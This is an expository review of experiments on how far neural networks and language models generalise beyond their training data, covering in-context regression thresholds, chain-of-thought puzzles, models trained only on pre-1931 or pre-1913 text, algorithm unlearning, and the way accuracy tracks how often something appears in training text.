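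A case with one input shows the difference. Suppose the stored list contains only the slopes 1 and 3, and the true slope is 2.4. The prompt gives two examples that happen to have no noise, 2.4 at *x* = 1 and 4.8 at *x* = 2. Slope 3 has squared errors of 0.36 and 1.44, which add up to 1.8. Slope 1 has 1.96 and 7.84, which add up to 9.8. The weights are therefore e^(−3.6) and e^(−19.6), or about nine million to one in favour of slope 3, and the list method predicts 30 at *x* = 10, where the right answer is 24. Ridge regression estimates the slope as 12/5.25, or about 2.29, and predicts 22.9. More examples would bring its prediction closer to 24, while the list method would put even more weight on slope 3 and still predict 30.

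With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the list method, excellent on old tasks and poor on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, its answers moved towards those of ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Giving the network more examples of each task made it rely more on the list below this threshold, but above it brought the network closer to ridge regression and so improved its performance on tasks it had never seen.

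The likely explanation is that the two methods take up different amounts of a network's capacity. A list of 32,768 tasks with eight coefficients each holds 262,144 numbers, and every further task adds eight more. A procedure for fitting a line takes the same room however many tasks there are. With few tasks the list is cheap, and with enough of them the procedure costs less. Two of the Stanford results support this account. Weight decay, a training setting that penalises large weights and so makes storage more expensive, lowered the threshold. Making a small network wider or deeper gave it more room for a list, and raised the threshold. (In a bigger network, extra width made no difference.)

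Above the threshold, the network didn't adopt the list, even though the list would still have given a lower training loss. A lack of space can't be the only reason. Raventós and colleagues considered whether the network held a blurred copy of the list, so they compared it with a deliberately blurred list, tuned to do as well as possible on new tasks. The transformer still did better. They suggest that training itself is somewhat biased towards the general solution. Consistent with this, even below the threshold, their small networks first moved towards ridge regression and only later towards the list.

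This experiment refutes the near-copies reading, at least as a claim about transformers in general. When the researchers raised the number of inputs from 8 to 16 to 32, the threshold rose from roughly 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵ to 2¹⁶ tasks. A learner that could only fill in between stored tasks would have needed exponentially more tasks as inputs were added, because the number of small cells needed to cover a surface grows exponentially with its dimension.

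Still, the new tasks came from the same bell-shaped distribution as the training tasks, so the network had learned from varied lines only how to handle other lines. Yadlowsky's networks were given a new function in every prompt, far more variety than the Stanford threshold required, but the functions all came from one or two families, and the networks could not handle sums of functions from different families. Lake and Baroni's first networks were trained on examples that used "jump" in only one way, while their later network was trained on words whose meanings kept changing. These results are consistent with each other if a network learns a general rule for anything that varies so widely in its data that storing each case would take a lot of capacity, and treats anything that never varies as fixed.

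### Reasoning in written steps

Language models often do better if they write out intermediate steps before the answer, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. A model that has seen each step in training might be able to combine the steps in an order that no training example shows. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, using strings of letters and mainly two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. An instruction names two operations in order, and the network has to write the intermediate string and then the result.

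Two operations, replacing every letter in a string and moving its first letter to the end, allow four instructions: replace twice, move twice, or do one of each in either order. Networks tested on instructions from their training got every string right. When Zhao and colleagues trained networks on three of the four and held out "move, then move", only 0.01% of final answers were right. The intermediate string was correct every time, so the networks could perform the move but went wrong at the next step. For APPLE, the first move gives PPLEA and the second should give PLEAP. Zhao and colleagues explain that the networks fell back on the most similar instruction they had seen, which would be "move, then replace", giving CCYRN.

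This mistake is understandable given the training data, in which an instruction that started with a move always continued with a replacement. A network that ignored the second operation named in those instructions would never have been penalized. Networks also ignored the instruction in another test. Those trained only on "replace, then move" and tested on "move, then replace" got every final answer right and every intermediate string wrong. They still replaced first and then moved, and their final answers were right because the two operations give the same result in either order.

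These networks had 456,976 possible four-letter strings to work on but only three instructions. Storing three instructions takes less capacity than storing a general procedure for following instructions, so on the Stanford account we should expect the networks to learn a list of the three. Failures with length look similar. Networks trained only on four-letter strings failed on strings of three and five letters, adding or dropping letters to get back to four.

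Zhao and colleagues call chain-of-thought reasoning "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. But they also found that the networks generalised quickly after further training in which only about 0.015% of the data, or 15 examples in 100,000, was of the missing kind. So few examples could hardly have taught the operations from nothing. The networks probably already had both operations and needed only to learn that one move can follow another. A strict defender of the familiar-combinations reading can correctly reply that, in this experiment, they had to learn this from the data.

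### Formulas at a measured distance

The experiments above classed each case only as inside or outside the training data. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) measured how far outside a case was. They gave a transformer 1,000 input-output pairs, and it had to write a formula that reproduced all of them. The formulas used one variable, the four arithmetic operations, and sine, cosine, exponential, logarithm and square root. The researchers listed every valid formula with up to six operations, about 7 million in all, and trained each network on a million of them.

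Each formula has a position in two spaces. Formulas are close together in the space of structure if they are built alike, and in the space of behaviour if their graphs have similar shapes. For example, *x* + *x* and *x* · (*x* + *x*) / *x* are built differently but have practically the same graph. Voigt and colleagues drew a boundary around the centre of each space, enclosing 80% of the formulas. They trained a network only on formulas inside the boundary, then tested it on unseen formulas from inside and outside.

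The network's first attempt was right 13.1% of the time on both sides of the behavioural boundary. It could produce graphs unlike any in its training set as long as it could build them from familiar structures. Its first attempt was right 18.8% of the time inside the structural boundary and 13.0% outside, a relative drop of about 30%. With ten attempts, the chance that at least one was right fell from 41.6% to 30.5%. Larger networks did better on both sides of the structural boundary, but the gap widened.

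The choice of training formulas mattered at least as much as the boundary. In a second experiment, Voigt and colleagues drew the training formulas from anywhere in the space but selected them for variety in structure, behaviour or both. The table gives the share of problems the networks solved on the first attempt.

| Training formulas varied in | Test varied in both | Test varied in behaviour | Test varied in structure |
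|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 15.5% | 13.2% | 18.4% |
| Behaviour | 9.9% | 30.5% | 10.6% |
| Both | 19.3% | 18.9% | 19.5% |

Training data that varied only in behaviour gave the highest score on any single test, but the worst results on the other tests. Data that varied in both respects gave about 19% on every test. This again suggests that a network generalises in the directions in which its training data vary.

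Voigt and colleagues interpret what their networks do as close to "fuzzy behavioral retrieval", partly because, on tests unlike the training set, the formulas a network found were on average closer to training examples than the ones it missed. They also suggest that much of what looks like reasoning in large models is interpolation among enormous numbers of examples, but they didn't test any large models. Distance from the training set may also go together with difficulty, since formulas far from the centre are probably harder for any solver to find. That could account for some of the 30% drop. The networks still solved 13% of the formulas outside the boundary, whereas a network limited to structures it had seen should have solved hardly any.

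The most pessimistic finding is that scores rose by about the same amount each time the researchers multiplied the computing power by the same factor, so steady progress would take exponentially more of it. The researchers didn't let the networks write intermediate steps or test and revise their formulas, as coding agents do, and for this reason they recommend combining networks with a search procedure.

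### Longer sums

Transformers trained on addition usually learn to add numbers of the lengths they have seen and fail on longer ones, whereas a learner that selected the shortest program would work out from short sums how to add numbers of any length. Hattie Zhou and colleagues offered an explanation in 2023 that resembles the account of lists and rules. As Voigt and colleagues summarise it, a transformer will handle longer inputs only if the method that works at every length takes less capacity than a shortcut tied to the positions seen in training.

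The way we write numbers makes the general method of addition harder. For example, 4,999 + 5,000 is 9,999, but 4,999 + 5,001 is 10,000, so the first digit of the answer can depend on the last digits of the question. If we write the numbers backwards, with the units first, each digit of the answer depends only on the two digits in that position and the carry from the position before.

Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, got past the length limit by letting a network extend its own training data. They started with a transformer of 14 million weights and 2 million correct sums, written backwards, of up to 16 digits. Such a network can usually add numbers one digit longer than those it was trained on. So they had it answer 50,000 sums of 17 digits, added its answers to the training data without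 checking them, trained it further, and repeated the process with 18 digits. The network eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly.

Unchecked answers weren't good enough for harder tasks. With numbers written the ordinary way, starting from 10 digits, accuracy collapsed after a few rounds. The network's wrong answers entered the training data and made the next round worse, which Lee and colleagues call an error avalanche. Since most wrong answers at new lengths were too short, they discarded any answer noticeably shorter than the longest in its batch. After 60 rounds with this filter, the network was still more than 98% accurate at 70 digits. (The abstract speaks of going from 10 digits to 100, but the detailed results for ordinary addition end at about 75.)

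For multiplication, the researchers added a vote: they trained five networks from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four agreed. On five-digit by six-digit problems, a single network was right 31% of the time on average, while 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were right. Without filters, the networks reached 13.7% accuracy on six-digit by six-digit problems after seven rounds. With both the vote and the length filter, they progressed from five-digit by five-digit problems to nearly perfect scores on nine-digit by nine-digit ones. In mazes, the networks used voting to progress from routes of at most 9 steps to routes of 30.

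Nobody gave these networks a correct answer to a sum longer than those in the starting set. A 70-digit sum is far outside the data that people supplied, but only one digit longer than the 69-digit sums that the network had already solved and trained on. The claim that a model can't exceed its training data stays true if the model's own answers count as training data, but then the limit moves outwards with every round.

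People supplied the problems, the order of difficulty and the filters. The length filter, for instance, depends on knowing that longer sums have longer answers. The method also requires networks that can already go slightly beyond their training data, and sometimes they can't. Networks that had to multiply without intermediate results did so badly on slightly longer problems that their answers couldn't be used for further training. But in copying and reversed addition, the more lengths the networks had trained on, the more digits beyond their training they could handle, as we'd expect if each new length makes it harder to keep a shortcut tied to particular lengths. Zhao's networks, which had trained on only one length, couldn't handle even one extra letter.

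### From small models to large ones

Some of these researchers repeated their experiments on models that had already learned from ordinary text, with mixed results. Zhao and colleagues found similar failures in networks from 62,000 to 3 billion weights, and again when they trained two existing language models, with 8 and 14 billion weights, on their letter puzzles. The second result shows that a large model can pick up the same shortcuts from narrow training data. It is weaker evidence of how such a model would follow the same instructions in plain English, where it could draw on its broad pretraining. Lee and colleagues found that pretrained models with 1 and 3 billion weights extended reversed addition further and in fewer rounds than the small network trained from scratch. The 3-billion-weight model did best, so broad pretraining and size seem to help even with a mechanical task like addition.

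The thresholds don't carry over to language models. Raventós and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to divide a large collection of text into tasks and count them, so we can't say whether a given skill is above or below its threshold. Yadlowsky and colleagues tried to make their experiment more like a language model by turning numbers into tokens, but the network hardly learned, and they left the question open.

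The dependence on variety is more likely to carry over, since it appeared with words, letters, formulas and functions. Ordinary text combines common words and common programming steps in too many ways to memorize, which should push a large model to learn rules for them. Text on rare subjects varies far less, which may partly explain the low scores in Brainfuck and Befunge-98. A larger network can learn more complicated rules, but it also has more room to memorize, and in the small Stanford networks extra room raised the number of tasks needed before the network relied on a rule. More text of the same kind wouldn't necessarily help. When those networks were trained on fewer tasks than that number, extra examples of the same tasks made them worse at new ones.

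## Models trained or altered to lack a subject

Small networks trained on invented puzzles tend to learn rules for whatever varies widely in their data. It's harder to find out whether a large language model does the same for a real subject, such as programming or physics, because the subject appears throughout its training text. The most direct test is to remove the subject. A model that relied on stored examples should then lose the skill, while one that learned more general procedures from the rest of the text should be able to rebuild some of it, perhaps with a few examples or hints.

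Researchers can leave the subject out of the training data, which requires training a new model, or train a finished model to forget it, which costs less but is less thorough. Either way, they need to compare the model with one trained in the same way on data that include the subject. Otherwise, if a model trained without programming data fails at programming, it is harder to tell whether it lacked examples or is weak in general.

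### A model from before 1931

The simplest way to leave a subject out of a model's training data is to use only text from before a chosen date, which produces a "vintage model". A vintage model with a cutoff at the end of 1930 should have almost no programming in its data, because nobody had yet written a program for an electronic computer. Ada Lovelace's 1843 notes on Charles Babbage's unbuilt Analytical Engine are about the closest thing to programming from before that date.

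In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present the largest vintage model they know of. It has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. They also trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb, a collection of web pages, using the same architecture and amount of computation.

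The programming test was HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, given to a series of vintage models and their web-trained counterparts. Each prompt included several randomly chosen Python functions to show the vintage models what Python looks like. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt worked (pass@100). The vintage models did far worse than the web-trained ones, though their scores rose slowly and steadily with more training computation. All of the vintage models' correct answers were either one-line programs, such as adding two inputs, or small changes to an example in the prompt.

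The most interesting success involved a cipher. The prompt contained a function that encodes a word by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, so that "talk" becomes "yfqp", and the model had to write the function that decodes it. The model copied the encoding function and changed the plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. They may be right, but a model that copies an example and varies it slightly could also produce the minus sign once in 100 attempts. Testing similar pairs, such as doubling and halving, would help distinguish these explanations, as would counting how many attempts made the right change.

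Levine and colleagues say the ability has a long way to go before it is notable. Still, even a small edit to a Python function counts against the strictest version of the near-copies reading, because nothing in the pre-1931 text resembles Python. The model must have learned from other material how to pick up a notation from a few examples and continue it. The result doesn't show that the model can do anything substantial with the notation.

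On standard tests, talkie did about as well as its twin in basic language understanding and numeracy, but worse in knowledge. Removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that the rest comes from the mix of subjects in old books and from errors in scanned text, because the software that transcribes page images often produces garbage. In controlled experiments, models trained on such text learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. The twin's data is therefore cleaner as well as more recent, and the cleaner text may explain some of its lead in Python, though most of that lead surely comes from having seen code.

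The date filter also lets some modern text through. An earlier version of talkie, with 7 billion weights, learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal laws. The 13-billion-weight model also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Modern text can get in when a catalogue gives the wrong date or an old book has a recent introduction. Levine and colleagues describe vintage models as free of contamination "by construction", but that is true only if the filter keeps out all modern text. They released the models without the training text, so outsiders couldn't search it for recent material. Willison (2026), in a blog post also called *Introducing talkie*, hoped they would share it later. The leaks that Levine and colleagues report are about history, and a modern preface is much more likely to mention Roosevelt than to contain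 Python, so the programming result is probably sound.

### Repairing software after more training

A developer who uses the name ricdomolm made *talkie-1930-coder* by training the pre-1931 model on 100,000 records of software-engineering sessions, in which an AI agent works through a programming task step by step. The model was tested on 446 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, each of which requires fixing a reported bug in a real Python project. In five runs it solved 23, 18, 20, 23 and 16 tasks, an average of 4.48%. The model card for its web-trained twin, ricdomolm's *talkie-web-coder*, lists the same training recipe and three runs with 31, 23 and 23 tasks solved, an average of 5.75%.

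The twin's measured advantage over the vintage model was fewer than six repairs out of 446, which is about the size of the variation between runs. The twin's two weaker runs matched the vintage model's two best, so the true gap could be zero or twice the measured one. The result therefore doesn't show that training on general text up to 1930 prepares a model for programming almost as well as training that includes the modern web.

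Both scores are also close to the bottom of the scale. On a similar but not identical test, ricdomolm's *mini-coder-1.7b* reports 26.8% for a model with only 4 billion weights. That model started from a modern Qwen base model and, according to *mini-coder*, trained on four times as many sessions. If the web-trained twin can hardly do these tasks despite having seen code, the test is too hard to measure how much seeing code helps. A test easy enough for the twin to solve half the problems would be more informative.

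A more basic problem is that both models have plenty of programming in their data after 100,000 sessions. A tie would show that models can learn programming late, but not that they can learn it without examples. We also don't know what the pre-1931 text contributed. Training a network with random starting weights on the same sessions would test this. If it also repaired about twenty programs, the novels and newspapers had added nothing. Neither model card reports such a run.

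### Keeping the future out

Later projects have taken more care to exclude text from after their cutoff dates. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights, on 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913. Chat training usually brings in modern text, so they restricted the example answers to words from the old source passages, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this".

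One test for leaks used questions about 1,744 historical events, some before each vintage model's cutoff and some after. Under a lenient standard that ignored the year, the chat version of talkie gave correct information about 0.9% of the events after its cutoff, and TypewriterLM's two chat versions did so for about 0.3% and 0.6% of theirs. These figures are low, but the models' knowledge of earlier events is also limited. TypewriterLM's better chat version recalled only about 20% of events from before 1914 under the same standard. The base version of talkie recalled 8.8% of earlier events, and the chat version recalled 53.3%. Most of that rise probably comes from learning to answer questions, so a base model's failure to answer questions about a subject is poor evidence that the subject is absent from its training data.

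TypewriterLM had learned about the foundation of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 through leaks in its training data. Luo and colleagues traced both leaks to the way some library catalogues date a journal by the year of its first issue, so that a volume from the 1960s was dated to the nineteenth century.

Liu (2026) had a worse problem with Classical Chinese in *Lüshi-1840*, because the open collections don't give publication dates. Liu initially dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines, which put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. The resulting corpus effectively ended in 1644, with twentieth-century material scattered through it. Liu then built a second corpus of 12,262 books with much stricter checks, and searched it for signs of later text that the cleaning rules hadn't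 checked for. The search found, among other things, a medical classic that still contained 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. None of Liu's tests on the finished model revealed this contamination, which suggests that questioning a model can't replace searching its data.

### Could a model have found relativity?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested the most ambitious use of a vintage model. According to *DeepMind CEO*, a February 2026 report in The Asia Business Daily, he would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He would consider a system that succeeded to be artificial general intelligence.

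Many of the ideas behind general relativity were already in print by 1911. Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, Bernhard Riemann had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory. If a model trained only on material from that time derived general relativity, the result would refute the near-copies and familiar-combinations readings, but a defender of the new-combinations reading could call the theory a recombination of these ideas.

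Nobody appears to have run the test as Hassabis described it, but experiments with one family of small models come fairly close. *GPT-1905* has 3.29 billion weights and learned from about 40 billion tokens of text from before 1905, the year Einstein published special relativity. To make *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the developers used reinforcement learning to train a sister model to reason about observations that nineteenth-century physics can't explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. They report a physics score of 0.58 for this version and say that a later one did better.

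The developers chose the observations and presented them as contradictions, whereas Einstein and his contemporaries had to work out which of many oddities mattered. Reinforcement learning may also leak modern knowledge. Whoever scores an explanation of the photoelectric effect presumably needs to know the right one, and thousands of such scores can push a model towards modern physics without showing it a modern text. Something similar happened to talkie's style. Levine and colleagues used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge its answers, and after this training an earlier version wrote in the numbered lists of web articles. According to the page for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard GPT-1900 base model had seen some text from after 1900, which is why there is a separate, stricter series.

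Models trained only on historical text are still too small for us to learn much from a failure on Hassabis's test. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens of such text, enough for a model about as capable as GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT. Web-trained models of that level didn't make discoveries on the scale of relativity either. The frontier models that have produced new mathematics were trained on far more text, and it's doubtful that anyone could train a model to match them on the text that survives from before 1911.

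### Making a model forget an algorithm

Erasing a subject from a finished model avoids the shortage of old text. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) made three open models with 4 to 12 billion weights forget one classic algorithm at a time. The 20 algorithms ranged from Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor to Strassen's method for multiplying matrices.

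The researchers first trained the model to decline questions about the algorithm. They then used reinforcement learning, in which another model judged the answers and rewarded those that were readable but revealed nothing about the algorithm. Next, they gave the altered model a programming problem whose time limit required the missing algorithm or one equally fast. The model could run Python code and submit several solutions. After each failure, a copy of the same model commented on what had gone wrong. The model had 128 trials for each combination of algorithm and level of help, spread over eight versions of the problem.

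For 9 of the 20 algorithms, none of the three models succeeded even once without hints. The table shows each model's average success rate and, in brackets, the number of algorithms it recovered at least once.

| Model | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1% (10) | 38.8% (13) | 72.5% (20) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6% (6) | 13.3% (9) | 46.6% (16) |
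| Gemma-4-12B | 35.2% (11) | 40.5% (14) | 73.2% (20) |

Difficulty explains much of the pattern. Of the 12 algorithms that a programming site rates as easier, the models recovered 11 without hints. The exception is Moore voting, which finds the item that makes up more than half of a list without keeping a separate tally for each item. It stores one candidate item and a counter. A matching item adds one to the counter, a different item subtracts one, and when the counter is at zero, the next item becomes the candidate. For the list A, B, A, C, A, it ends with A. The program is only a few lines long, but the idea that different items can cancel each other out isn't obvious. With step-by-step hints, one of the models wrote it correctly every time.

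Zhao and colleagues conclude that current models have a limited ability to invent algorithms. They treat the recovery rates as an approximate upper limit on this ability, since some memory of each algorithm may have survived. On average, 90–96% of answers to test questions revealed nothing about the target algorithm, but the figure was only 72–82% for Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest routes, so some of the recoveries may be recollections.

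A model can also appear to have forgotten an algorithm when it hasn't, because rewarding it for not revealing the algorithm may have taught it to avoid it. Zhao and colleagues reply that they left programming tasks out of the forgetting stage, and that the models did much better with hints, so they hadn't lost the ability to write the code. This answers the concern about outright refusal but not fully the one about avoidance, because a model that avoids an idea when working alone might still follow it when the prompt spells it out.

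Forgetting sometimes damaged other abilities too. Gemma's score on a mathematics competition fell from 82.2% to 45.6% after it forgot how to reverse the Burrows–Wheeler transform, a step used in data compression. Its failure to reinvent the method may be due as much to this wider damage as to the missing knowledge. But such damage can't explain every failure, because Qwen3-4B-Thinking forgot Strassen's method with no loss on the same competition and still never rediscovered it without step-by-step hints.

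Few people would have found Strassen's algorithm either. It multiplies two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of the obvious eight, and mathematicians had multiplied matrices for about a century before Strassen published it in 1969. A small model's failure to find it in 128 trials shows only that the model is less inventive than Strassen. To learn more, we would need to know how programmers who had never seen these algorithms would do with the same tools and feedback.

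In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues left the weights unchanged but stopped the models from writing the algorithm's name. Across four models, including two with 27 and 31 billion weights, the average success rate fell by 23.2 percentage points. They take this as a sign that models depend heavily on memorised knowledge, which they access through the name. The drop is good evidence that the models usually retrieve these algorithms instead of working them out. It is weaker evidence that they couldn't work them out, since the share of algorithms they solved at least once fell only from 98.8% to 92.5%.

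More feedback had a limited effect. Without comments on its failures, Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote less in each round and sometimes gave up. It succeeded in 20.5% of trials. Its success rate rose to 30.1% with comments from a copy of itself and 36.6% with comments from a stronger model, but it recovered 10 algorithms in all three cases.

### Filtering a modern collection

Filtering text before training avoids the side effects of making a trained model forget, and a filter that removes one subject leaves the rest of the modern web in place. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed documents about biological threats from a large modern collection, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on what remained, and compared them with a model trained on the full collection. The filtered models lacked the removed knowledge, and the researchers observed no loss in unrelated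 abilities. The models could still use such information when it appeared in the prompt.

This is a cleaner separation than talkie or the forgotten algorithms offer. It shows that a model's knowledge of one subject can depend on a small part of its data, while its ability to read and reason depends on the rest. But much of the missing knowledge is of facts that somebody had to observe. A model can't reason its way to the result of an experiment it has never read about, so not knowing the result isn't evidence that the model generalises poorly. An algorithm is a better test of generalisation, because a clever enough reader could work it out from a description of the problem.

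### Knowledge that is spread over many documents

A narrow filter can remove one subject but leave closely related ones. A model that has forgotten Dijkstra's algorithm may still know Prim's, which finds the cheapest set of roads that connects every town. The two are almost the same program. Dijkstra's adds the town with the shortest total distance from the start, while Prim's adds the town with the shortest single road to any town already connected. Despite this similarity, Gemma recovered Dijkstra's in 88.3% of trials without hints, but Prim's in only 3.1%. Perhaps this is because the model kept trying Kruskal's algorithm, a well-known and quite different method that solves the same problem as Prim's but was too slow. If so, related material left in the data can hinder a rediscovery as well as help it.

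Even a small amount of text that gets past a filter may matter. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained models on Polish text from 1800 to 1918 and found that between 0.04% and 0.38% of the hand-transcribed part of the corpus was later text. If talkie's training data had a rate of 0.1%, it would contain 260 million tokens of later text. The networks in the letter-puzzle experiments learned a missing combination from an even smaller share of examples. The comparison is loose, because those examples came in a concentrated final stage of training, but a filter that catches 99.9% of the text on a subject may still leave a model able to deal with it.

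A wide filter removes more than the intended subject. Leaving out everything written after 1913 removes computers, but also the way people write now. Luo and colleagues measured the effect of this with HellaSwag, a test of picking the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. On questions that needed no modern knowledge, TypewriterLM scored 36.2% and a modern model, Qwen3-4B, scored 66.2%. They then had Claude rewrite a set of these questions in 1800s prose, so that baking cookies might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". TypewriterLM's score rose to 40.0% and Qwen's fell to 54.0%, so wording alone accounted for about half of the 30-point gap.

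*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (Chen, Lian and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, a model with 318 million weights trained on Classical Chinese from which every English letter and Arabic numeral had been deleted. The model's errors were measured as perplexity, where a score of 100 means it predicted the text as well as if it had been guessing among 100 equally likely tokens. Its perplexity was 2.5 times as high for modern ideas in classical style as for ordinary classical prompts, and 123 times as high for English, at about 28,000. Its vocabulary has only 16,000 tokens, so on English it did worse on average than blind guessing. If this model failed at arithmetic in Arabic numerals, we'd learn nothing about its ability to reason about quantities. The pre-1931 model had a milder form of the same handicap in Python, since it had to learn the notation and solve the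 problem at once. A fairer test of what it can work out about computing would put the problems in the English of 1930, as instructions for a human clerk.

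## How the scores of large models follow what is common in their training text

Few subjects are completely absent from a modern training set, but some occur millions of times and others once or twice. Researchers can therefore study the effect of training data without removing any of it, by counting how often something occurs in the text and checking whether a model does better on what is common. A model that has learned a general rule should do about equally well on common and rare cases of the same task.

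Most of these studies date from 2022 to 2024 and used models far weaker than today's, so they are better evidence of how models learn than of what current models can do.

### Numbers, facts and pictures

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. It was trained on the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte collection of text, so they could count how often each number appeared. They asked the model to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50, with two solved examples in the prompt. Accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher when the first number was among the most common 10% than when it was among the least common 10%, although even the rare numbers occur millions of times. The scores for 24 and 23 differed by more than 20 points.

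Part of this gap probably arises because the ten or so most common numbers below 100 almost certainly include 1, 2 and 10, which are easier for anyone to multiply by. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and accept that they may have missed such factors. The gap also varied with the task. On addition problems, GPT-J was right 88% of the time and the gap was about 17 points. When converting decades to years, which only requires putting a zero on the end, the model reached 99.6% with eight examples in the prompt and the gap disappeared. Any gap has to shrink as scores approach 100%, but we'd also expect it to disappear once a model has a rule that works for every number.

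The evidence that frequency matters is stronger for facts. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues took quiz questions, such as which city Dante was born in, and counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer (here, Dante and Florence). The accuracy of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, rose from 25% on questions with about ten such documents to over 55% on those with about 10,000.

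The researchers checked whether questions with fewer relevant documents in the training text were simply harder. People did best on the questions with the fewest documents, but they had the relevant text in front of them, so this only shows that obscure facts are easy to look up. In a better check, the researchers deleted every document relevant to a sample of the questions, about 30% of the collection, and trained a new model with 4.8 billion weights on the rest. On the questions that had lost many documents, it did much worse than a model trained on the full collection. Both models answered the same questions, so difficulty can't explain the drop.

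Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion weights, over 5,000 times as many as BLOOM, to answer questions about rare facts well from memory. Letting the model search for a document takes far fewer resources. The finding is limited evidence about generalisation, because nobody can deduce a fact such as Dante's birthplace.

The result that people quote most often in this debate concerns pictures. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, studied 34 models. Ten were versions of CLIP, which matches images with captions, and the others generated images from text. The researchers counted how often 4,029 concepts, such as goldfish and abbeys, appeared in the training data. For CLIP, the accuracy on a concept followed a simple pattern:

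accuracy ≈ *a* + *b* · log₁₀ *n*

Here *n* is the number of training examples that show the concept, and *a* and *b* are constants that differ between models. Steady gains need exponentially more data. If *b* is 10 percentage points, for example, going from 100 examples to 1,000 adds 10 points, the next 10 points take another 9,000 examples, and the 10 after that take 90,000 more.

The pattern remained, though scores were lower, when researchers removed the 50 million examples most similar to the test images from a training set of 200 million. It also held for models trained on 30 million artificial examples with a different mix of concepts. This second result makes it less likely that the difficulty of the concepts explains the whole pattern, since a concept that is rare on the web need not be rare in an artificial collection.

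Still, the formula comes from comparing different concepts within a training set. Nobody trained a model on ten times as many pictures of a rare concept, such as wormsnakes, to see how much it improved. Larger models also did better on rare concepts. On a test of 290 of them, CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet, but among the larger models each extra point on ImageNet went with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts. And naming a picture, like knowing Dante's birthplace, depends largely on having learned what the name refers to, though most people could roughly guess what a wormsnake looks like.

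### A common cipher and a rare one

Comparing two versions of a task that require the same steps helps separate rarity from difficulty. McCoy, Yao and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). They expected autoregression, the next-token prediction used in pretraining, to affect the models even on tasks that have nothing to do with likely wording.

One task was to decode a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. "Well" becomes "Jryy" with a shift of 13 and "Iqxx" with a shift of 12. The shift of 13 is over 100 times as common in internet text as the shift of 12, because people on message boards use it by convention. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13. It decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when the shift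 was 12.

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-4 on all 25 shifts, each time telling it the shift and showing it an example. It was right at least half the time for shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common, and less than 3% of the time for every other shift. It scored 82% on a shift of 1, 76% on a shift of 3 and 2% on a shift of 2. Any procedure that counts along the alphabet would handle all three. GPT-4 seems instead to have learned a few separate substitution tables, much as the letter-puzzle networks learned a list of three instructions. But it wasn't copying whole answers, since few of the test sentences can have appeared in cipher in its training data.

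Sorting gave a useful comparison because people ask for reverse order at different rates for words and numbers. The counts below come from C4, a large public collection of web text.

| Task | Mentions of the order in C4 | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Words, alphabetical | 95,942 | 80% |
| Words, reverse alphabetical | 629 | 32% |
| Numbers, ascending | 21,562 | 82% |
| Numbers, descending | 31,378 | 80% |

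Sorting backwards was therefore not a problem in itself. Lack of practice also makes the alphabet harder backwards for people, but they get it right with a pencil and some time.

GPT-4 could sometimes do versions of a task that probably never appeared in its training text. Pig Latin moves the opening consonants of a word to the end and adds "-ay", so "street" becomes "eetstray". McCoy and colleagues invented a version, Boar Etruscan, that adds "-uv" instead. GPT-4 correctly converted 39% of sentences into Pig Latin, and the unfamiliar ending reduced this to 13% for Boar Etruscan.

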